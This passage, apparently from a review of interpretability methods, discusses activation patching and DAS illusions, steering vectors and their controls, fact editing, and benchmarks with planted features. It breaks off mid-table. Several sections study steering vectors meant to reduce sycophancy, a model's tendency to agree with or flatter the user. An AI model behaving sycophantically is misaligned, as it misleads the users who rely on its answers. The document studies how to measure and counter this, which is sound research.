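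Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1. Copying unit 3 changes the output from 1 to 5. If we instead leave unit 3 alone and patch along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the other two units, we get the same output. The source activation is (5, 0, 5) and the base activation is (1, 0, 1), so they differ by about 2.83 along v. Adding 2.83 × v to the base gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the variation in unit 1 to switch on unit 2, and its effect on the output is identical to that of a successful patch of unit 3.

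Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small with the two texts about Mary and John. They used DAS to learn a direction in the eighth layer's MLP, a part of the network that processes each word's activation separately. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributed little to the task. For comparison, they learned another direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. They measured the difference between the model's scores for the two names:

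fall = 1 − (difference after patching ÷ difference before)

A fall of more than 100% means that the model now prefers "John".

| What they patched | Fall in the difference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
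| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in "Mary", even though that activation includes everything along the learned direction. Removing the part of the learned direction that cannot influence later layers also removed most of the direction's effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the equivalent test, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a genuine success for DAS.

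They expect such misleading directions to be common in MLPs. This one has 3,072 internal units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its internal dimensions are disconnected from its output. Those dimensions provide plenty of variation that can combine with a dormant direction to produce a misleading one. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with a stronger effect, so the effect cannot depend on anything the MLP had learned.

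### Are these effects illusions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that well-supported examples would be evidence of latent causal structure in the network.

Their main technical objection is that the test also rejects unit 3 in the small network. Removing the disconnected part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so unit 3 loses 80% of its effect.

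However, this result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which returns the output to 5, so unit 3 passes. Rescaling therefore shrinks the apparent illusion, whereas Wu and colleagues say it would enlarge it. The misleading direction also passes, because only one direction affects this network's output and every remainder points along it. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works in a larger one.

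Their objections to the GPT-2 evidence are stronger. An IIA of 4.2% means that the patch almost never changed the answer, and they treat this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also point out that a large percentage fall in the difference can reflect a very small change in probability. If the model's probability for "Mary" drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the difference falls by about 50% but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one decision, so three with effects this large could together change the answer.

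In a separate experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned directions that changed the model's answer for one pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that Makelov's group tested each direction on the same pair it was trained on. Such a direction could just insert the source's answer, without representing locations in general.

Both groups accept that patching a direction can have an effect when patching the whole MLP activation does not. This effect shows that patching can control the output, but it is poor evidence that GPT-2 normally uses this MLP to transmit the position of the name, especially since random MLP weights can produce the effect too.

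### How often interventions use hidden pathways

Patching often creates activations that the model would not produce on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that always lie within a circle. If the circle has radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They found such departures with DAS, SAEs and patches along average differences. A departure is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but it can mislead researchers if it activates a hidden pathway.

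*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how readily DAS finds these pathways by adding some to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not change the models' normal answers. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". When the pathways made later units unusually active, 81–100% of DAS's successes on this task depended mainly on the added pathways. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share was 0.2–7% for GPT-2, whose own signal was strong, but it reached 76% for the largest model.

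Liu and Chen could not reliably find the misleading successes by measuring how far the patched activation was from normal activations. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance. They got better results by forcing unusually active units in later layers back into their normal range and measuring how much of the effect disappeared.

By this test, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions in the unmodified models relied on unusually active units. This is reassuring, but the test detected at most 2.6% of misleading successes when the added pathways kept every unit within its normal range and made only the combination of values unusual. It also flagged about 30% of successes on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the most obvious directions. They could not confirm that these successes were misleading because they did not know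 the correct mechanism.

### Flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm

DAS normally only rotates the activation before swapping coordinates. The theory behind it, called causal abstraction, also allows non-linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), the researchers prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves the task perfectly. The proof makes four other assumptions:

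- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information.
- At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

If every input has its own activation, a sufficiently flexible map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input, computes what the algorithm would do, and selects an activation that produces the required output. The map then implements part of the algorithm itself, so perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) does not show that the network implements the algorithm.

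Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to answer yes if the items matched within both pairs or within neither, and no otherwise. With linear maps, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stopped representing the separate comparisons. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so that apparent finding disappeared. On a task with only two possible answers, the most complex maps reached over 80% even on randomly initialised networks.

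The same problem appeared in Pythia language models on texts like the one about Mary and John. Non-linear maps matched models with random weights to the algorithm almost perfectly. They could also match two of the smaller models at some stage of training, although those models never learned the task. But for one algorithm in the comparison task, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps were still too limited. Although the theorem shows that a suitable map exists, training may not find it.

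Restricting the map to a rotation makes it much harder for the map to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, IIA with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy during training, while IIA with an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfect from the start of training. However, the restriction assumes that the network represents each variable along straight directions, so linear DAS may miss a variable that the network uses but represents in a curved way. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe this assumption, but they have no general way to decide how complex a map should be.

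Testing on new examples gives some protection without assuming linearity. When the training and test texts contained different names, the non-linear map's IIA was low, so the map had apparently learned something specific to the names in the training texts.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Even a linear map with one direction can exaggerate an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show this in *Whose Effect Is It?* with a film review that a language model completes with "great" or "terrible". They patched the readout, the last activation before the output. Replacing the whole readout has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole review, so they set this effect to 1. Patching only one direction, learned with DAS, had an effect of about 3.

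To first order, which means treating the output as changing in a straight line, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole:

effect of whole = effect of part + effect of the rest

If the whole activation has an effect of 1 and the part has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of −2. The part may therefore have a larger effect because it leaves out something that pushes the output in the opposite direction, and not necessarily because it represents sentiment more purely than the whole activation does.

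A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose the source and base activations differ by Δ = (1, 0), and the output rises equally with both coordinates, so its gradient is w = (1, 1). Patching the whole activation raises the output by 1. Patching along a direction d of length 1 raises it by

effect = (w·d) × (d·Δ)

The effect is largest when d points halfway between Δ and w. That patch adds about (0.854, 0.354), for an effect of 1.207. The rest of Δ is (0.146, −0.354), for an effect of −0.207. The patch gains its extra effect by changing the second coordinate, even though the two inputs have the same value there.

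For any one pair, the largest possible effect is

largest effect = ½ × (w·Δ + ‖w‖ × ‖Δ‖)

Patching the best single direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation unless w and Δ point the same way. If they are at right angles, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching a single direction still can, as in the dormant-pathway cases. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the readout in tasks with two possible answers. By their formula, patching a single direction at that angle can have about 3.3 times the effect of patching the whole activation.

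### Changing only the training objective

DAS tends to find these directions because its usual loss keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, even after the effect exceeds that of patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this loss with one that penalises the squared distance from the whole-activation effect, so overshooting counts as an error. They trained with both losses from the same initial directions, in 14 language models and on tasks from six published sources.

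At the readout, the usual loss produced an effect significantly above 1 in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 across models. With the squared-error loss, the median distance from 1 was only 3%. The models and data were the same, so most of the excess came from the loss.

A single location inside the network usually accounts for only part of the total effect. In six smaller models, DAS with the usual loss had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. The effect was also too large with a squared-error loss that targeted the total effect, but it was close to that of whole-activation patching when the loss targeted that effect at each location. Much of the excess came from changes in attention, which controls which earlier words the model draws on. Patching a learned direction can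 increase attention from the last word to the patched word, even where patching the whole activation would not.

### What this does to published scores

CausalGym is a benchmark that ranks methods for finding causally important directions on 29 language tasks. DAS comes first, with a median score two to three times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that this lead is the amount by which DAS exceeds what the network itself produces at those locations, and is not evidence that DAS finds better ones.

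The released CausalGym code also swapped the base and source word positions, which affected 19 of the tasks. When Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected this, the scores of simpler methods, such as the difference between average activations, rose close to those of whole-state patching on those tasks. DAS still scored higher than whole-state patching on all 19, at each of the five model sizes they retested. Of the methods compared, only DAS has an objective that rewards a larger effect, so the ranking favours it for a reason unrelated to accuracy.

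Some of the benchmark's findings hold after the correction. CausalGym used DAS to trace how a model passes information through sentences with words such as "no" and "ever", and the route it described also appears with whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz also re-examined a published sentiment direction that scored 109.8%, compared with 100% for whole-state patching. Their repeat gave 114.7%, but the uncertainty interval ran from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the direction may not outperform whole-state patching.

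They propose reporting every learned effect beside the whole-state effect at the same location. Because a location may matter only in combination with another, they also patch it together with one other part of the text and use the larger of the two estimates of its effect. Here are some results for the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it":

| Location | Learned direction | Whole activation | Ratio |
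|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | not meaningful |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

Patching only the learned direction makes "cherished" at layer 10 look more important than "sweet" at layer 8, but patching the whole activation reverses this order. At "I", patching the learned direction has a small effect, but they detected none from patching the whole activation, so the small effect is not evidence that the model uses that location. They also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed, which removed 89% of the learned direction's effect at "cherished".

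The comparison needs only a few extra runs of the model, but it measures only the size of an effect, so it can't show whether the direction is correct. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than the whole activation, at 140.7% against 123.6%. In their three-unit network, the misleading direction would pass with a ratio of 1, because it changes the output from 1 to 5, as patching all three units does.

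## Steering and editing success

Unlike patching, steering adds the same vector to the activations whatever the input, and model editing changes the weights permanently. Either intervention can change a model's behaviour as intended without altering the representation that the model normally uses. Yet researchers often conclude from such a success that they have found how or where the model represents something.

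### From a change in behaviour to a concept

For the flattery direction introduced earlier, the formulas at a chosen layer are

v = average activation on flattering examples − average activation on candid examples

new h = h + c × v

Here h is the activation while the model writes its reply, and c sets the steering strength. If the replies become more flattering, there are several possible explanations, but researchers usually conclude that v represents flattery.

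Any large change to a model's activations can disrupt its behavior. If the model normally answers "no" to 95% of questions, almost any change that makes it less certain will produce more "yes" answers, even if the change has nothing to do with agreement.

The vector may also overlap with other directions. If the flattering examples are more enthusiastic than the candid ones, the vector will contain enthusiasm too, which alone might produce compliments. Steering may also work through a route that the model doesn't normally use, like the dormant pathways that learned patching directions can activate.

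Even without these problems, success doesn't single out one vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that for small steps

change in output ≈ c × J·v

where J lists how much each output changes with each number in the activation. If a vector n has no effect on the output, so that J·n = 0, then v + n steers just as well as v. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two numbers, adding (1, 0) has the same effect as adding (1, 5), although the two vectors point in very different directions.

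They also tested this on two language models and five traits, such as politeness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to v made little difference to the steered text. For sentiment in one model, two ways of building the vector gave directions with a cosine of −0.54, but their effects were about the same. However, the test compares the two steered models with each other, so two vectors that both did almost nothing would also pass, which may be what happened with the sentiment vectors. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on these results.

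### Editing facts where tracing did not find them

An early warning came from research on editing facts. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that is meant to locate a fact inside a model. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Researchers then copy activations from the clean run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, to see which restore the answer.

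Earlier researchers had used tracing to choose which layers to edit, and their edits worked. This seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it did. They took 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew and traced each one. They then used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine different layers. For each edit they computed

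rewrite score = (probability of the new answer after − before) ÷ (1 − before)

If tracing shows where to edit, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to rewrite there. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

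The 94.7% is probably due largely to the last layer. Average scores were above 96% at every other layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But those high scores also make editing a poor test of location. If an edit works at nearly every layer, its success at the layer that tracing identified is very weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

Hase and colleagues also tried an editing task that resembled tracing more closely, in which they added noise to the subject and edited the model to give the true answer. Tracing predicted success on this task to some extent, though the choice of layer still mattered far more. These results don't prove that tracing locates facts wrongly, because an edit made elsewhere in the model might override a stored fact without changing it.

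### Which methods steer best

If steering success were a good measure of interpretability, the methods that explain a model best should also steer it best. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared a dozen methods on lists of 500 concepts, using two layers in each of two Gemma models. Each method had to make the model bring a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

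score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. Wu and colleagues also measured how well most of the methods detected whether a text contained the concept:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
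| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked best, although prompting doesn't help explain the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than the difference between averages, which takes much less compute.

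Detection scores did not predict steering scores. The probe detected concepts about as well as the difference between averages, but its steering score was less than half as high. Choosing the SAE latent with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. The direction that best separates two groups of activations need not be the direction in which they differ most, so a direction that detects a concept well can steer poorly when added to the activations.

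Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bad descriptions of the latents explain some of the SAEs' poor performance. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a partial rebuttal, labelled latents by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. The selected latents steered almost as well as LoRA, though not as well as prompting. But the selection also used a score that predicts whether a latent will steer well, and kept only the 50 best matches. The result shows that some SAE latents steer well, but most may still steer badly.

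### Description scores and steering gain

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared interpretability and steering performance across whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how well a language model could describe its latents, and its steering performance with the AxBench method.

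The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between description scores and steering scores was 0.298, so in a random pair of SAEs, the one with better descriptions also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs but indistinguishable from zero among the two least sparse groups. Description scores therefore help predict steering, at least for sparse SAEs, but not well enough to replace a steering test.

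Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. In Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328. The correlation between the description scores and each SAE's steering gain (its percentage improvement from this selection) was −0.069, with an interval that included zero.

They conclude that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes for the most effective latents. That doesn't follow, because a percentage gain doesn't measure how well an SAE steers. An SAE that improves from 0.10 to 0.20 gains 100%, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.35 gains only 75% but still steers better. The near-zero correlation shows only that description scores don't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection.

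### A tennis latent that produced soccer

Researchers at Anthropic have used steering to check the descriptions of individual latents. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried this with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. One latent was described as "mentions of tennis and related terms". The model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball without steering, soccer at a steering strength of 1, and tennis at a strength of 2. The tennis completion also praised Serena Williams and Roger Federer.

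A researcher would have considered the description confirmed after testing only the higher strength, but might have rejected it after testing only the lower one. The results may differ because the latent promotes sport in general as well as tennis. They may also differ by chance, since Ronge and colleagues fixed the random seed and show one completion at each strength.

Steering can also expose a bad description. A latent labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The latent seems to respond to the letters "coff", which steering only on prompts about coffee would not have revealed. Ronge and colleagues chose examples that illustrate problems, so their results don't show how common such latents are.

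### Random directions as a control

Researchers usually compare a steering vector with random directions to rule out general disruption as the cause of its effect. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined how informative this comparison is. They studied a vector at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says. On 128 prompts, they measured how much steering raised the model's score for the non-sycophantic answer relative to the sycophantic one.

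Two directions of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so Luo and colleagues equalised the directions' side effects rather than their lengths. They ran the model on unrelated prompts and measured the KL divergence between its word probabilities with and without steering, which is zero if steering doesn't change the probabilities. They then adjusted the strength of each direction until the divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11.

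They compared the vector with three kinds of directions, 320 of each. The first kind was completely random, and the second consisted of random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most. They built the third kind the same way as the vector, from the same pairs of examples, but chose at random which member of each pair counted as positive.

| Control | Directions that beat the vector's average effect | Typical size of the cosine with the vector | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
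|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 of 320 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Main directions of variation | 0 of 320 | 0.34 | 8% |
| Shuffled examples | 4 of 320 | 0.58 | 25% |

The steering vector raised the score by 4.23 on average, more than any random direction did. Four shuffled directions raised it further, but they pointed largely the same way as the vector, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80. The p-value for the shuffled control is (1 + 4) ÷ 321, or 0.016, which is above the threshold of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set in advance but below the more common 0.05.

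Random directions are an easy control to beat because, in a space with d dimensions, their cosine with any given vector is typically only about 1 ÷ √d. All 320 were therefore almost perpendicular to the steering vector. A vector that only partly matched the concept could also have beaten them.

To see how much of a match is necessary, Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 control directions by their cosine with the steering vector:

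| Average cosine | Average effect, as a share of the vector's own |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Directions more than 70 degrees away from the steering vector still had nearly three quarters of its effect on average. A researcher who had found one of these directions would have seen steering succeed and could easily have called that direction the anti-sycophancy direction. These directions came mostly from the model's own activations, so they may share more with the vector than the cosine suggests. The figures also cover only one behaviour, layer and model.

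In the same table, directions that pointed the opposite way from the vector lowered the score, and reversing the vector lowered it by 3.90. This is evidence against general disruption as the whole explanation. Disruption may still account for some of the vector's effect, because perpendicular directions raised the score by over a quarter as much as the vector did.

### Why shuffled examples are hard to interpret

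Shuffling the examples may not remove the original direction, though it seems like a stricter control because it keeps everything about the data except the consistent labels. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and the difference within each pair has length 1. Each difference has a component of 0.6 along a direction that all the pairs share and a component of 0.8 along a direction of its own.

With the correct labels, the shared components add up to 100 × 0.6 = 60. The other components mostly cancel, leaving a length of about √100 × 0.8 = 8, so the sum points almost exactly along the shared direction. If the coin flips reverse 45 of the 100 pairs, which is a typical imbalance, the shared components add up to only (55 − 45) × 0.6 = 6, but the others still have a length of about 8. The shuffled vector then has a cosine of about 6 ÷ √(6² + 8²) = 0.6 with the original direction.

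Shuffling made the vector much shorter, but researchers rescale it before steering, and that restores its effect. More data would not help, because with 10,000 pairs both lengths would be ten times as large and the cosine would stay the same. Luo and colleagues show that the typical size of the cosine is approximately

A = typical component of a pair's difference along the steering vector ÷ typical length of the difference

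For the sycophancy vector, A was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and dataset, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.98.

A shuffled direction may therefore beat the steering vector because the two are nearly the same. Luo and colleagues stress that the p-value is still valid, since shuffling the labels within each pair would be a fair comparison if those labels were arbitrary. But failing the test is poor evidence that the steering vector is unrelated to the concept. They recommend publishing A and the cosines alongside the result, which takes no extra runs of the model.

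To check that their full test could be passed, Luo and colleagues applied it to vectors that make a model continue English text in French, and these passed in both models they tried. The French test used a different shuffle, which kept half the pairs and reversed the other half. In the example above, an equal split would cancel the shared components completely, so this shuffle was probably easier to beat.

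### Correcting the user or contradicting them

A steering vector can also produce the intended behaviour for the wrong reason. A vector that makes a model disagree with everyone would appear to cure sycophancy in any test where the user is always wrong. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one where the user was wrong and one where the user was right. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each model in two ways.

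In all four cases, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, but in three of them it also lowered that score when the user was right. The vectors seem, at least in part, to have made the models more likely to disagree with the user. The examples used to build such a vector can cause this. In one of the study's datasets, every positive reply began with "No" and every negative one with "Yes", so a vector built from it could partly represent a tendency to say "No".

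The results were different when three people rated answers that the models had written freely. DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, and no less often when the user was right, which looks like genuine correction. Qwen barely changed. In another experiment, with 1,024 new factual claims, steering raised Qwen's score for the correct answers but didn't detectably change how many it got right.

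### What steering establishes and when it works

A steering experiment with suitable controls shows that the intervention has a causal effect at the strength tested. For example, adding a steering vector to layer 28 of Qwen3-14B raised the score for non-sycophantic answers on the prompts tested, with side effects of about 0.1 on the KL measure. This kind of result may be enough for someone who only wants to control the model, or for an auditor who wants to see how a model behaves in an altered state, as in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 discussed later. A claim about what the vector represents needs further evidence.

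Whether steering works can depend on the strength used and the prompt. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which one fixed strength was too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that vectors that work on average can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual prompts. The sycophancy vector also moved the score by at least 1.5 in the wrong direction on seven of the 128 prompts.

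Researchers can partly predict which vectors will work. Braun studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. It was also more reliable when the positive and negative activations were well separated along the vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was

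signal-to-noise ratio = ‖v‖² ÷ (variance of the positive activations + variance of the negative activations)

It correlated at 0.76 with steerability, measured as how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose with steering strength.

They also built artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. The higher the signal-to-noise ratio, the closer the steering vector tended to be to that direction (rank correlation 0.91). This is some reason to trust a vector from well-separated examples more than one from noisy examples. But the artificial data had a single true direction by design, and a real model may not have one. If the positive examples were also more enthusiastic than the negative ones, the two groups would be even better separated, but the vector would still mix enthusiasm with the intended concept.

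Vectors steer most reliably when the paired differences agree. Agreement also makes A large, which keeps the shuffled directions closest to the original. The shuffled control therefore tests a vector's direction least well when steering works best.

Failed steering is equally hard to interpret. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a vector may fail at a given layer. The model may not have computed the concept yet, or it may represent the concept in a non-linear way that a difference between averages cannot capture. In the second case, a non-linear probe might still find the concept.

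## Benchmarks with planted features

A failed steering experiment is hard to interpret because researchers rarely know how the model represents the concept. One remedy is to plant a known dependency in the data or the model and test whether a method finds it. But a model trained normally on altered data may ignore the planted feature, so researchers have to check that the model uses it. If they force the model to use the feature, it may no longer resemble the models they care about.

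### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them at random positions into photographs of scenes. Each image therefore had an object label and a scene label, such as "dog" and "bamboo forest". They used 10 kinds of object and 10 kinds of scene, with 1,000 images of each combination. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

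Removing the objects from the images tested what each network used. The object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, no better than guessing, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. Replacing the scenes with grey had the opposite effect. A saliency map should therefore give an object more weight when explaining the object network than when explaining the scene network. The benchmark, BAM, checks only this comparison, so it doesn't require knowing the object's exact importance.

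One BAM score is the average attribution to the object in the object network minus the same average in the scene network. A second uses only the scene network and counts how often the dog gets less attribution than the scenery it covers. For a third score, Yang and Kim adjusted a dog-shaped patch until it had almost no effect on the output, then checked whether the attribution to that area stayed about the same.

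Of the saliency methods, Grad-CAM had the highest contrast between the two networks. It also did best on the other two scores, along with plain gradients, which had low contrast. Most other methods gave the ineffective dog patch much more attribution in over 80% of images. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 randomisation tests, again produced maps that changed little between networks.

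Yang and Kim also varied how well the dog predicted the type of scene. When only the bamboo forests contained dogs, removing the dog lowered a scene network's accuracy on those forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten kinds of scene contained dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. The dog clearly mattered more to the first network, but that network still recognised 78% of the forests without it, so for most individual images we don't know how much attribution the dog should receive.

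### Cues that a model has to use

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, wanted a stronger guarantee that a network relies on the planted feature. They re-examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background matched the label perfectly. Its creators had assumed that a network trained on it relied on the background. Zhou and colleagues found that such a network could do well using the background alone, the animal alone or both, so an attribution map that marked the animal might have been faithful.

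Their solution is to make the original image useless. They took photographs of two bird species, kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. Without any further cue, a network's expected accuracy is at most

highest expected accuracy = the larger of r and 1 − r

At r = 0.5, the bird gives no information about the label. A cue, such as a watermark, was then added to every image with a positive label. A network that gets 190 of 200 test images right has almost certainly used the cue, since guessing would get about 100 right.

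The score is the share of attribution that falls where the cue appears or would have appeared. The area counts even when it is empty, because a network can recognise the negative class by the absence of a watermark. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of cue, and 70 of the networks were more than 95% accurate. Nearly all the attribution for these 70 networks should have fallen inside the area, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the area covered 40% of the image. A random map would score 40% in that case. Most methods detected a watermark better than its absence.

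This standard is slightly too strict for some cues, though not for watermarks. A network may detect an unusually bright area by comparing it with its surroundings, and then some attribution outside the area would be faithful.

In a similar experiment on beer reviews, Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Since the labels were random, the networks had to be using the articles to reach their accuracy of over 97%. Researchers often use a network's attention weights to measure each word's importance, but over 11 training runs the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, got only 10.3% of the attention.

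Models that first select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone did much better, selecting almost only articles. But when half of each review contained articles unrelated to the label, they sometimes selected the irrelevant articles and missed the informative ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" before any real analysis, testing their chosen method on a model that is certain to use a known feature.

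### Networks with known circuits

Altered data can establish which feature a network uses, but not how the network processes it. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a readable program into transformer weights, so researchers know every step of the computation. The paper acknowledges that compiled networks are limited and unrealistic, and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way. Zhang and colleagues defend AttributionLab, which uses a network with hand-set weights, as a controlled laboratory for testing methods before deployment. SynthSAEBench uses artificial activations to test sparse autoencoders in a similarly controlled setting.

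*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to contain known circuits, which are sets of components that carry out particular computations. Training a network only on a program's inputs and outputs would not guarantee that it follows the program's steps, so the training also includes interventions. Swapping a circuit component's activation between two runs must have the same effect as swapping the corresponding variable in the program, and swapping activations outside the circuit must have no effect.

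The researchers used the benchmark to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which uses patching to test connections one at a time, did substantially better than two versions of a method that learns which parts of the network it can switch off. ACDC's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of a method that approximates patching with gradients. Methods based on patching may have an advantage here, because the training controlled how these networks respond to patches. Each network also contains only one circuit, whereas a language model does many things at once.

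### Spurious features that the tester doesn't know about

The researchers who score these benchmarks know where the fault is, but an engineer inspecting a model for faults doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In their example, an engineer receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and isn't told that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

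They used X-rays of hands, from which a network estimates the patient's stage of bone development, as well as knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the training images for one class, they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network relied on the planted cue, they added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes:

spurious score = images that switch to the planted class ÷ all images tested

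A network with a score above 0.85 counted as spurious, and one with a score below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as normal.

They then applied four saliency methods to images that contained the tag and used SSIM, as in the randomisation tests, to measure how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high value is good for a spurious network because the map reveals the fault, but it is a false alarm for a normal network.

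| Method | Hands, spurious network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, spurious network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

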